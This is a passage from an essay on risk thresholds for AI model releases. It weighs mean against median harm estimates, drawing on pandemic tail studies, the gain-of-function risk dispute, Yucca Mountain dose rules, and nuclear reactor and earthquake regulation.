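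Both teams would report 14,000 if they used the median. Medians have also varied less than means between studies of earthquake risk. But the median is stable here only because it doesn't depend on the part of the distribution that the teams disagree about, so it would be 14,000 even if everyone agreed that the heaviest tail was correct.

The disagreement matters only if the limit lies between the candidate means. The invented developer's limit is 25,000, so its release fails on every row. With a limit of 100,000, the release would pass with the lognormal and fail with any of the Pareto tails. A company can therefore calculate the mean with the thinnest and heaviest tails that anyone would defend, and argue about the tail only if the release passes with one and fails with the other.

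### Why averages of past disasters are usually too low

Averaging past disasters instead of assuming a tail usually gives too low a figure, because most short records, like the 30 attacks in the earlier example, miss the rare events that account for much of the mean. A short record that happens to contain one of these events gives too high a figure. These errors cancel out over many possible histories, but analysts have only one, and it probably contains too few extreme events.

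A longer record helps little when the tail is very heavy. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, 68% of the mean comes from the worst 1 in 72 events. A record of 72 events has a 37% chance of containing none of these. In a distribution this heavy-tailed, the worst 1 in 1,000 events still supply more than half of the mean, and a record of 1,000 events would contain only one of them on average.

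Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39% of the deaths. Without it, the mean falls to about 3 million, but the median hardly changes.

The deaths appear to follow a curve with an infinite mean, which is impossible because no epidemic can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. If H is the world population, L is the smallest toll under study and y is an epidemic's toll, the stretched toll is

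φ(y) = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)].

With H at 7.7 billion, the stretch hardly affects any epidemic on record. The Black Death goes from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. A toll of 7 billion would become 18.5 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population would become infinite. The stretched tolls have no upper limit, so a generalised Pareto curve can describe them without contradiction. Cirillo and Taleb fitted one to the epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, about a third of all the epidemics, then reversed the stretch to get a finite mean.

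The researchers estimated the shape ξ at 1.62, which corresponds to a Pareto exponent of about 0.62. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated a mean toll of 20.1 million, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million. With smaller epidemics included, their method raised the overall mean from 4.9 million to 7 million. To check the shape, they changed every toll at random by up to 20%, and separately removed up to seven epidemics, 10,000 times each. In both tests, the estimated shape consistently implied an infinite mean before the cap was applied.

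The correction is fragile. With the published shape and scale, the mean for epidemics above 200,000 deaths seems to be about 57 million, while 20 million matches the fitted curve's mean for epidemics of all sizes. If so, the published calculation counts the rarity of large epidemics twice, and the overall mean should be about 20 million instead of 7 million. The shape estimate, ξ, also has a standard error of 0.52. With the same scale, lowering ξ by one standard error would reduce the 57 million to about 14 million, and raising it by one would increase it to about 147 million.

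Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a lognormal to the same 72 epidemics, leaving out the part of the curve below 1,000 deaths. The lognormal fitted the full range significantly better than a Pareto curve. For the 21 largest epidemics alone, those above about 350,000 deaths, the improvement was too small to rule out a Pareto tail. The estimated Pareto exponent also kept rising when Corral raised the minimum toll, as it would if the data were lognormal. Simulated lognormal data passed the graphical tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of an infinite mean.

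Corral's lognormal has a finite mean, but the published parameters put it at about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the historical average. More than half of that mean comes from tolls above the world's population. Capping those tolls at 7.7 billion lowers the mean to about 14 million, still almost three times the historical average. Both sides' curves therefore imply that averaging past epidemics understates the risk, even though the two sides disagree about the shape of the tail.

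*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) concludes that decisions about pandemics shouldn't rest on an expected average or a point estimate. This objection applies to the median as well as the mean, because a median is also a point estimate and contains even less information about the tail. Cirillo and Taleb want planners to focus on the extremes, as Dutch engineers did when they used the distribution of the highest sea levels to design dykes.

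### How two estimates came to differ by a factor of 40 million

In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a virus more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. In the debate that followed, two numerical estimates of the same danger differed widely.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk that a laboratory accident would cause a pandemic by multiplying the rate of laboratory infections by the chance that one would spread around the world. US laboratories had recorded four infections at the relevant safety level in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. They put the chance of global spread at between 5% and 60%, which gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year.

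To estimate the death toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the share of people infected in past influenza pandemics, 24% to 38%, by a world population of 7 billion and a fatality rate of 1% to 60%. Their expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Their 2015 erratum corrected the upper figure to 1.6 million and the lowest pandemic toll from 2 million to 20 million, but left the lower figure of 2,000 unchanged.

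The range comes from multiplying all the low inputs together and all the high inputs together, so its ends aren't percentiles and its middle is neither a mean nor a median.

Fouchier, a virologist who runs such experiments in Rotterdam, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015) that the historical data did not reflect his laboratory's precautions. He started from the same accident reports and calculated that an infection followed by further spread would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years. Even if each such event killed 1.6 billion people, a rate of once in 33 billion years would give an expected toll of only about 0.05 deaths a year.

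At the upper ends of the two ranges, the probabilities differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks that factor down, using Fouchier's figure of ten people with access to the laboratory. The last column gives the objections in Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

| Fouchier's assumption | Reduction in the estimate | Objection |
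|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved viruses, and the rate should be per person | 14 times | Seeing no infections doesn't show that the rate is below one in the period |
| The laboratory has better containment and training | 10 times | The factor is arbitrary, and material can leave the laboratory by mistake |
| Staff have vaccinations | 3 times | Many workers in the historical data were vaccinated too |
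| Staff take antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 times | The exposure has to be noticed |
| Vaccinated and treated staff would spread less virus | 100 times | The evidence suggests a factor of 5 to 8 at best |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 times | There are no data for this factor, and it too requires detection |
| The virus would spread less well between people | 2 times | The experiments were meant to reveal dangers to people |

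Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research*, cites an estimate that 5% to 15% of laboratory escapes would go undetected. If 5% went undetected, quarantine could not reduce the risk by more than a factor of 20, even if it worked perfectly in every other case.

Fouchier says he doesn't know how much the better containment helps and describes a factor of 10 as conservative. But multiplying central guesses for several safeguards gives something like a median, which can be far below the mean. If quarantine is equally likely to reduce the risk 10 times or 1,000 times, the central guess is a reduction of 100 times, but the average remaining risk is about 5% of the original, a reduction of only 20 times.

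Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time*, multiplied a 0.03% chance of a laboratory infection reaching the community by a 10% chance of worldwide spread to get a 3 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic. With Klotz's toll of 140 million deaths, that comes to 4,200 expected deaths. Fouchier (2015) responded that Dutch and US inspectors had approved his laboratory's procedures, and that many of the criticisms applied equally to research on natural viruses.

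A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was less extreme than Fouchier's. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), it put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in this research at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, which is far easier to work with than a factor of 40 million.

Choosing the median wouldn't have settled this dispute. Fouchier and his critics disagree about the central values of the factors, so their medians would differ enormously too. The median was stable in the first table only because everyone accepted the same central estimate.

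### The chance that the model is wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby end their reply with an argument from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the improbable*. When a calculation gives an extremely low probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong can be much larger than the probability itself. The overall probability of a disaster is

P(disaster) = P(model right) × P(disaster if right) + P(model wrong) × P(disaster if wrong).

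Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's model is wrong, and that the yearly risk is then 0.01%, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone contributes a yearly risk of one in ten million, about 3,000 times Fouchier's figure of one in 33 billion. His precautions may be as good as he says, but his calculation can't establish a risk that low unless people are almost perfectly certain that it is right.

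The same correction enlarges the tail of a harm estimate. If the worked distribution has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, in which case expected deaths would be 1 million a year, the mean rises from 57,000 to about 104,000. The median rises only to about 15,600. A 5% chance that the true harm is zero would lower the mean by just 5%, because harm cannot fall below zero.

This gives a company at least as much reason to distrust a low mean as a high one. But it doesn't show how probable an error is or how bad the consequences would be. If the outcome with a 5% chance were 10 million deaths a year instead of 1 million, the mean would rise to about 554,000, and a company has little evidence for choosing between those two death tolls.

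### Pulling extreme estimates towards a prior

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take calculated expected values literally. He was writing about charities, where a rough calculation can make an unusual project look thousands of times better than the alternatives. A surprisingly large result is often a sign that the calculation contains large errors. The remedy is to treat the result as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is what the analyst would have believed before seeing it.

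With lognormal distributions, the combined median is a weighted average on the log scale. The weights are one divided by each log variance, so the more certain source counts for more. If the prior has a log standard deviation of p and the estimate has one of s, the weight on the estimate is

(1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/p²).

Suppose analysts would have guessed 1,000 deaths a year for a new model before doing the detailed calculation, and they now treat the distribution it produced as a measurement with a log standard deviation of 1.68.

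| Log standard deviation of the prior | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3,200 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 7,500 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 9,400 | 31,000 |

With a confident prior, the mean falls from 57,000 to 6,000, which is well within the hypothetical developer's limit, but with a vague prior the release fails. The analysts now disagree about the width of the prior instead of the tail of the estimate. They may find this easier to discuss because they can compare the prior with the history of other technologies.

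Karnofsky's argument concerns which distribution to use. After the analysts combine the estimate with the prior, the resulting distribution still has a mean and a median, and the reasons for comparing the mean with the limit still apply. They also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Righetti's estimate already draws on the frequency of rare crimes, so a prior based on those crimes would shrink it too much. A prior can also raise an estimate. One based on the record of laboratory accidents would raise Fouchier's figure by a very large factor.

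Tiny probabilities of enormous harm can also dominate expected values, and shrinking estimates is partly a response to this problem. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises or threatens something so vast that even a minute chance he is telling the truth outweighs every ordinary consideration.

A limit on expected deaths has a milder form of this problem. The invented developer's limit of 25,000 deaths is 1/320,000 of the world's 8 billion people. Anyone who can persuade the company that a release has more than a 1 in 320,000 chance of killing everyone within a year can block it, whatever the rest of the evidence shows. No experiment could distinguish that chance from 1 in 3 million. If people can make the same claim about every model, the limit will stop every release and won't help identify the dangerous ones.

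The problem is bounded if the company counts only deaths in a single year. A one in a billion chance of killing everyone adds only eight expected deaths, and describing a worse outcome can't increase that number. If the company also counts the lives of future generations, the bound disappears and a very small probability can dominate the calculation again. The company can also ask for a mechanism that connects the release to the disaster, since only the probability added by the release counts towards marginal risk. Using the median would stop tiny probabilities from dominating, but it would also exclude a 10% or even a 40% chance of catastrophe.

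### Can an expected loss be infinite?

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how uncertainty about the spread of a risk can make its expected cost infinite. Researchers have limited data on how much the planet will warm, so they don't know exactly how wide their distribution should be. Accounting for this uncertainty gives the distribution a much heavier tail, even if it would be a bell curve if they knew the width.

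A lognormal harm estimate behaves similarly. Suppose analysts agree on a median of 14,000 deaths a year but think the log standard deviation is equally likely to be 1, 1.68 or 3. The three means are about 23,000, 57,000 and 1.26 million, which average to 447,000. The widest curve contributes 94% of that average. The median is still 14,000. If the analysts allow for ever larger standard deviations whose probabilities fall too slowly, the mean is infinite.

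Weitzman combined the heavy tail with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together they imply that a society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly. He took this as a warning that a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on its assumptions about extreme outcomes, not as a recommendation. He also warned that imposing a lower bound on consumption makes the answer finite but very sensitive to the bound.

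Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the result holds only under special conditions. It requires both a heavy tail and the assumption that ruin is infinitely bad, and people don't behave as if they believed that assumption. They accept small risks of death every day, and no society would pay an unlimited price to remove the smallest chance of disaster. Nordhaus also argued that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens.

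Nordhaus's first reply applies fully to a limit on deaths, because deaths can't exceed the population and so their expected number is finite. But Weitzman's warning still applies in a weaker form, since the mean depends on that cap. Whether the second reply applies depends on the kind of release. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model after the first signs of misuse, which makes the most extreme outcomes less probable. It can't withdraw an open-weight model, and an epidemic may begin before anyone notices a warning sign.

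The company should fix the cap, the shape of the tail and any prior before it knows which choices would let the release through. It should also publish the mean with the cap halved and doubled, as Glennerster and colleagues did for pandemic losses. If some reasonable choices put the mean above the limit and others put it below, the evidence doesn't settle whether the release is within the limit, and a median below the limit wouldn't change that.

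### Is there enough evidence for any number?

Some sceptics think the evidence is weak for the whole estimate, not only the tail. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence and found it young, often speculative and sometimes poorly documented. In one study, 45 people planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM, and the LLM made no significant difference to the quality of the plans. OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit in a similar study with 100 people. Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that getting information is only an early step towards an attack, and that nobody had measured how better information affects the later steps.

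Deliberate misuse is harder to quantify than the accidents in the gain-of-function dispute. Laboratories keep at least incomplete records of infections, but, as *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) notes, the actions of malicious people are unpredictable, and their risks may be impossible to estimate with confidence. Batalis, a biosecurity researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, she says, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge prevents attacks. The United States alone awards almost 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet attacks remain extremely rare.

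Peppin and colleagues reviewed tests of models from 2024 or earlier, and some of the newer evidence is less reassuring. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the troubleshooting test from the forecasting survey, which its designers meant to be hard for anyone without practical experience. In December 2025, OpenAI described a later model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only 5% to 7% of the participants in either group completed the three core tasks, and participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource.

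Peppin and colleagues asked for an analysis of the whole chain from motive to epidemic, and Righetti's model supplies one. It also accounts for the rarity of attacks by trained biologists by assuming that only 0.3 in a million of them would try in a given year. The model can't improve the evidence for that figure, but a sceptic can use it to see which factor to dispute and how much a different value would change the result.

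Thin evidence is a poor reason to prefer the median. An analyst who trusts the inputs less should widen the distribution, which raises the mean if the median stays the same. A sceptic who instead believes that AI assistance probably makes no difference can express that as a probability. If there is a 50% chance that the release adds no deaths, and a 50% chance that the lognormal fits to Righetti's figures are right, the mean increase falls from 49,000 deaths a year to 24,500. The invented developer's release would then just pass a limit of 25,000 additional deaths. If the chance of no added deaths were only 40%, the mean increase would be 29,400 and the release would fail.

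The mean therefore falls in proportion to the sceptic's confidence that there is no effect, but the median increase drops abruptly to zero once the chance of no effect goes above 50%, however many deaths the other possibility involves.

A sceptic who refuses to give any probability has neither a mean nor a median to compare with a limit. The company would then have to rely on a capability threshold, and would still need some view of the likely harm to decide which test score is too high.

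## How have other regulators chosen?

Nuclear regulators have also had to choose between means and medians. Their most detailed public dispute over this choice concerned Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed judging the site's long-term safety by a median, but in 2008 it adopted the mean instead.

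### EPA's case for the median

EPA set the limits on radiation doses from the site, the Department of Energy designed the repository and predicted the doses, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether the predictions met the limits. By law, EPA's limits had to be consistent with the recommendations of the National Academy of Sciences, which had advised protecting people at the time of greatest risk. That time could be hundreds of thousands of years away. According to NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009), EPA's first rule covered only 10,000 years, and a federal court overturned that cut-off in 2004.

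EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2005) proposed extending the compliance period to a million years. The mean radiation dose would have to stay below 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years, and the median dose below 350 millirem a year after that.

The doses were for one hypothetical person living near the site, whose habits would expose them to more radiation than most people. The Energy Department simulated the repository many times, varying uncertain quantities such as how fast the waste containers corrode, and each simulation gave a different dose.

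EPA's main worry about the mean was that cautious assumptions would inflate it. Analysts who are unsure about a process often pick a value that overstates the dose, and the effects of these choices multiply. If they double each of three factors to be safe, the estimated dose is eight times too high. EPA thought the highest simulated doses might describe physically very improbable situations, and that a few of these doses could dominate the mean. An international review team had already complained that the Energy Department mixed cautious assumptions with statistical ranges, so its reported mean wasn't a true mean.

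The agency also pointed out that the mean could be far from the centre of the distribution. In some of the Energy Department's results, for periods after an early volcanic intrusion or an accidental drilling, the mean dose was above the 95th percentile. Rare events can easily cause this. If 3% of simulations give 1,000 millirem and the rest give nothing, the mean is 30 millirem and the 95th percentile is zero.

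A mean of 30 millirem is not a typical result in that example, but EPA also assumes, in the same document, that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. On that assumption, a 3% chance of 1,000 millirem carries the same cancer risk as a certain dose of 30 millirem. The median dose is zero, which would imply no risk. If the limit is meant to keep cancer risk low, the mean is the right summary even when it is above the 95th percentile.

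EPA also considered the geometric mean but rejected it because very small doses influence it too much. A simulation can produce a dose of 10⁻²⁰ millirem, which is effectively zero. If 99 simulations give 100 millirem and one gives 10⁻²⁰, the geometric mean falls from 100 to about 60. Analysts would also have to delete every dose of exactly zero, since zero has no logarithm. The median avoids both problems and doesn't require the doses to follow any particular distribution.

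### The critics' reply

*Public Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Draft Revisions* (Kamps, 2005), written for a group campaigning against nuclear power, cites an Energy Department assessment in which the peak dose had a mean of about 600 millirem a year and a median of about 200. The site would therefore meet a limit of 350 on the median but not on the mean, like the invented developer's model.

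The State of Nevada (2005), which opposed the repository, gave a median of around 300 millirem and a mean about three times as high. These figures differ from those Kamps cited, but the median again meets the 350-millirem limit and the mean exceeds it. In a covering letter, the state called the choice of statistic "statistical gerrymandering". It calculated that a limit of 350 millirem on the median equalled a limit of about 1,000 on the mean, almost 70 times the limit for the first 10,000 years.

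To illustrate the problem, Nevada described a city planning its flood defences. Engineers model five storms and predict 0, 1, 4, 45 and 650 deaths. The city might accept the median of 4 deaths, but the mean is 140. Nevada also argued that the repository would pass on the median even if 149 of 300 simulations showed it killing everyone nearby, provided the other 151 showed doses below 350 millirem.

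Nevada's best reply to EPA was that if cautious assumptions made the Energy Department's model overstate doses, the department should correct the model, and EPA had no reason to change the statistic. The state also argued that the model was too optimistic, particularly about the metal in the waste containers, which had undergone only short laboratory tests. Switching to the median is also an unreliable correction. If an assumption doubles the dose in every simulation, the median doubles along with the mean. The median helps only when the exaggeration is concentrated in the highest results, and it then also fails to reflect any genuine high doses.

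A weaker criticism came from Kamps, who took a median limit of 350 to mean that half of the doses people received could be higher. But the distribution came from simulations of one hypothetical person, and did not describe how doses would vary within a population. If one of the high simulations were correct, everyone who lived like that person would get a high dose.

Nevada also argued that no site could be adequate if 42% of its simulations exceeded the limit. Applying the limit to the mean wouldn't necessarily make that percentage small. If a lognormal distribution has a mean three times its median, and the mean is exactly at the limit, the true value still has a 23% chance of exceeding the limit. A regulator who wants high confidence that the true value is below the limit has to apply the limit to a high percentile.

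The charge of gerrymandering is hard to prove, since EPA gave reasons for its choice. But the Energy Department had published its projection before EPA proposed the median, and the choice of statistic decided whether the site passed. According to Nevada, EPA had also considered many of the same arguments in 2001 and chose the mean anyway, saying it would reflect high doses without giving too much weight to the worst cases. A regulator can avoid most of this suspicion by choosing the statistic before seeing the estimate.

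### The return to the mean

The final rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), directs NRC to use the arithmetic mean for both periods. It also lowers the limit after 10,000 years from 350 to 100 millirem a year.

EPA explained its return to the mean in only two paragraphs. Many comments had pointed to a sentence in which the Academy recommended that "mean values of calculations be the basis for comparison" with the limits. EPA had written in 2005 that the Academy did not explicitly recommend any measure, but in 2008 it concluded that using the mean at all times was straightforward and clearly consistent with the Academy's advice, as the law required. It added that the arithmetic mean was consistent with its general standards for nuclear waste and with how regulators had applied them at another repository.

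These reasons are legal and practical. In giving them, EPA neither withdrew nor answered its earlier argument that a few extreme simulations can distort the mean. The 2008 rule is therefore good evidence that the law and earlier practice favoured the mean, but weaker evidence that EPA had changed its view of the statistics.

EPA derived the old figure of 350 millirem by comparing natural radiation in different places, and commenters objected that natural radiation is not necessarily safe. The new limit of 100 millirem instead follows an international limit on the public's exposure. It is also close to the roughly 110 millirem a person would receive each year outdoors near the site from cosmic rays and the ground.

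The next table converts each limit into a limit on the mean, using Nevada's estimate that the mean was three times the median.

| Rule | Limit, millirem per year | Statistic | Equivalent limit on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years, all versions | 15 | Mean | 15 |
| After 10,000 years, 2005 proposal | 350 | Median | 1,050 |
| After 10,000 years, 2008 rule | 100 | Mean | 100 |

The later limit was about ten times stricter. The number fell by a factor of 3.5, and the change of statistic accounts for the other factor of three. Anyone comparing only the two published numbers would miss almost half of the change on a logarithmic scale.

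NRC had to follow EPA each time. It had chosen the mean in 2001, reasoning that the mean dose correctly expresses the risk to a person. In 2005 it proposed adopting EPA's median, and in 2009 it adopted the mean again.

The agencies also restricted what could go into the mean. EPA ended the period at one million years, partly to prevent endless argument about when the highest dose would occur. NRC specified a distribution for the amount of water seeping down to the repository, with a range of 10 to 100 millimetres a year and a mean of 37. It had earlier proposed a range of 13 to 64 and a mean of 32. The Energy Department could leave out any event with a yearly chance below one in 100 million.

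Rules like these partly address the complaint that analysts can choose a convenient tail. An AI regulator could adopt a similar cut-off. A scenario that would kill all 8 billion people, but has a yearly chance below one in 100 million, adds fewer than 80 expected deaths a year, so leaving it out would make little difference against a limit of 25,000. But the regulator would have to stop a company from dividing one dangerous scenario into many that each fall below the cut-off.

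Applying a cut-off also takes judgement. According to EPA, published estimates of the yearly chance that a volcano would disrupt the repository ranged from one in a million down to about one in 1.9 billion, which extends well above and well below the cut-off. The Energy Department included volcanoes in its assessment.

### What later projections showed

The Energy Department applied for a licence in June 2008, four months before EPA published the final rule, so it had prepared its calculations for a median limit of 350 millirem. NRC describes how the department obtained both the mean and the median.

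The department first separated chance variation, such as the timing of earthquakes, from uncertainty about fixed quantities, such as how easily water flows through the rock. It took 300 possible sets of values for the fixed quantities and calculated the expected yearly dose for each set by averaging over the chance events. It then found the mean and median of the 300 expected doses at every future date. The same two-step method gives a usable median for rare attacks.

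The highest mean dose was about 0.2 millirem a year in the first 10,000 years and about 2 millirem a year afterwards. The second figure is a fiftieth of the final limit and about 1/300 of the 600 millirem mean that critics had cited in 2005.

The median must also have passed. Doses can't be negative, so the median can't be more than twice the mean, because the upper half of the simulations alone would then push the mean above its stated value. The highest median dose after 10,000 years was therefore at most about 4 millirem a year. The choice of statistic made no difference to the result in 2008, though in 2005 it had seemed to decide the site's future.

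Changing from the median to the mean multiplied the earlier estimate by three, while estimates fell by a factor of 300 between the two assessments. The choice of statistic still matters, because a regulator has to decide using the estimate available at the time. But neither statistic can protect a decision against such large changes in a model's results. An outsider would reasonably want to know which assessment was closer to the truth.

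*Yucca Mountain Design Meets NRC Regulatory Requirements, SER Volume Three Says* (Dillon, 2014) reported that the NRC's staff had found the design acceptable and concluded "with reasonable expectation" that the Energy Department had shown compliance with the rules for the period after the repository closed. By then the project had largely stopped. The department had called it unworkable in 2010 and moved to withdraw the application, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the commission closed its review after Congress stopped funding it. The commission therefore never used the mean-based limit to decide whether the repository could open.

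### Reactor accidents

Reactor regulators moved from medians to means earlier. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large attempt to estimate the probability of severe accidents at nuclear power plants. It reported medians, including a chance of core melt of about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Critics objected to the Reactor Safety Study's use of medians and to its error ranges. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The two problems are related, because a wider estimate with the same median has a higher mean.

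With 100 reactors, the study's median implies about a 0.5% chance each year that one melts down. The table shows how the chance based on the mean depends on the width of the estimate.

| 95th percentile divided by median | Mean divided by median | Yearly chance of a meltdown among 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| 25 | 6.8 | 3.3% |

A reader who knew only the median would not learn that the review had given reason to worry more about meltdowns. Analysts who report the mean have to revise it when they discover they were overconfident.

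In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted mean estimates for its safety goals. One goal limits an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The rate of deaths from other accidents is itself an average, so a median estimate of reactor risk would not be comparable.

The commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, extends the same approach to changes that plant owners want to make. Under the guide, owners compare mean values with its risk guidelines because of how the commission developed those guidelines. The means have to account for uncertainty in the inputs, so an owner can't just use a best guess for each one.

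The guide also covers marginal risk, treating an increase of less than one in a million in the annual chance of core damage as very small. It allows increases of up to one in 100,000 only if the plant's total annual chance is below one in 10,000, and calls for owners to track the cumulative effect. The limit on the total stops many small increases from adding up, as they could under a moving baseline for AI releases.

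### Earthquakes

The same commission was still using medians for earthquake hazard in the late 1990s. Two major studies, by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, had estimated how often strong shaking would affect nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Large earthquakes are rare there, so the studies relied heavily on expert judgement. Their medians agreed fairly well, but their means differed considerably. A single outlying expert can cause this by raising the mean without moving the median.

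The commission's Regulatory Guide 1.165, published in 1997, used the median. It based the design of new plants on the level of shaking that, by the median estimate, had a one in 100,000 chance of being exceeded each year. This gave plant owners and regulators a figure they could agree on, whichever study they trusted. However, agreement between medians does not show whether an outlying expert is right, and it hides the disagreement that most needs investigation.

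In 2007 the commission published Regulatory Guide 1.208, which uses mean hazard. It aims for a mean yearly chance of about one in 100,000 that an earthquake begins to permanently deform important structures. The 1997 limit used the same number, but for the median chance of shaking rather than the mean chance of damage, so the two limits can't be compared by number alone.

Earthquake specialists debated the choice during the same period. In *Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2005), Abrahamson and Bommer objected to the routine use of the mean. Analysts weight competing earthquake models, and taking the mean treats these weights as probabilities. Abrahamson and Bommer regarded the weights as judgements of the models' relative merit, and preferred that decision-makers openly choose a percentile to reflect how much confidence they want.

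They were also concerned about very rare earthquakes, for which the models disagree most. As the disagreement grows, the mean moves to a higher percentile, just like the mean of a lognormal harm estimate when the estimate widens. A regulator who always uses the mean therefore applies different levels of confidence to different earthquakes, perhaps without noticing.

McGuire, Cornell and Toro responded with *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005), which relies on the rule that the probability of an event is the mean of its candidate values. Musson's *Against Fractiles* (2005) also defends the mean ("fractile" is another word for quantile).

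The objection about weights also applies to percentiles, because an analyst needs the same weights to calculate them. The objection about confidence is stronger, because the mean's percentile does change with the width of the estimate. A regulator who cares about confidence should report that percentile. But the same sensitivity makes the mean respond when the models assign a higher probability to disaster.

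### What carries over to AI misuse

The statistical arguments apply to AI as much as to nuclear power. A company that thinks its harm estimate contains exaggerated assumptions should correct them instead of switching to the median. It should also choose the limit and the statistic together, since changing only one can make the rule several times stricter or laxer.

The division of responsibility at Yucca Mountain is also worth copying. EPA set the limit, another agency made the estimate and a third checked it. Even so, critics suspected that EPA had fitted the limit to the estimate. The suspicion would be much greater if a single AI company did all three jobs and stood to profit from releasing the model.

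Past evidence is less useful for forecasting AI than for forecasting conditions at Yucca Mountain, where EPA expected analysts to use at least two million years of geological history. The site changes slowly, with the nearest fault that might matter moving by about 0.02 millimetres a year on average, so its past is a reasonable guide to its future. AI systems can change greatly within a year, and one matched expert virologists at troubleshooting experiments several years earlier than forecasters had predicted.

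Estimates based on physical evidence can also vary widely. The highest estimate of the chance of volcanic disruption was about 1,850 times the lowest. Survey answers about the share of science graduates who would attempt a biological attack varied even more, by a factor of 10,000. But a regulator used the mean in both the volcanic and seismic cases despite very large disagreements, so wide uncertainty alone is not a reason to think that a mean is unworkable for AI misuse.

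The more important difference is that earthquakes and corroding metal don't respond to safety measures. Suppose an AI model has five safeguards against misuse, each covering a different route to the same information. Four fail 1% of the time and the fifth fails 50% of the time. If attempts were spread evenly over the five routes, about 11% would succeed. But attackers who discover the weak route will use it, and half their attempts will succeed. An estimate based on the average failure rate would be too low by a factor of almost five, whether the company reported the mean or the median.

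Companies can respond too, by repairing the weak safeguard or withdrawing the model, as long as they still control it. Unlike the harm from an earthquake, the harm then depends on which side learns faster.

Almost all the risk in an estimate of AI misuse comes from deliberate attacks, which nuclear regulators mostly left out of their calculations. Yucca Mountain had a separate test for human intrusion, but the NRC describes the intrusion as a drilling accident in which the drillers don't notice they have hit a waste container. The NRC's 1986 safety goals excluded sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring the risk.

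## When is a percentile or a tail average better than either?

Some critics of the mean wanted regulators to use a high percentile instead. Abramson suggested the 85th, while Abrahamson and Bommer left the choice to decision-makers. A threshold can also limit the chance of exceeding a stated harm, the average harm in the worst cases, or how often events of each size happen.

### Percentiles and exceedance limits

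A limit on the 95th percentile requires analysts to be 95% confident that the true figure is below the limit. The 95th percentile of the distribution in the worked example is about 222,000 deaths a year, almost nine times the fictional developer's limit of 25,000. The release would pass only if the limit applied to the 63rd percentile or lower. A percentile suits a regulator who mainly wants to know whether harm will exceed some threshold, such as the number of patients hospitals can treat, and cares much less about how far it exceeds it.

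The same rule can be written as an exceedance limit. A 95th percentile below 25,000 deaths means the chance of more than 25,000 deaths is below 5%. In Koessler and colleagues' example for AI, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. In the worked distribution, the chance of exceeding 25,000 deaths a year is 36%, and the chance of exceeding a million is 0.55%. The release would fail a 5% limit at 25,000 deaths but pass a 1% limit at a million, so a company could get the verdict it wants by choosing the severity after seeing the estimate.

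An exceedance limit also requires a choice between mean and median. In the earlier two-rate example, the chance of a million deaths in a year is 1.08% by the mean and 0.1% by the median, so only the mean exceeds a 1% limit.

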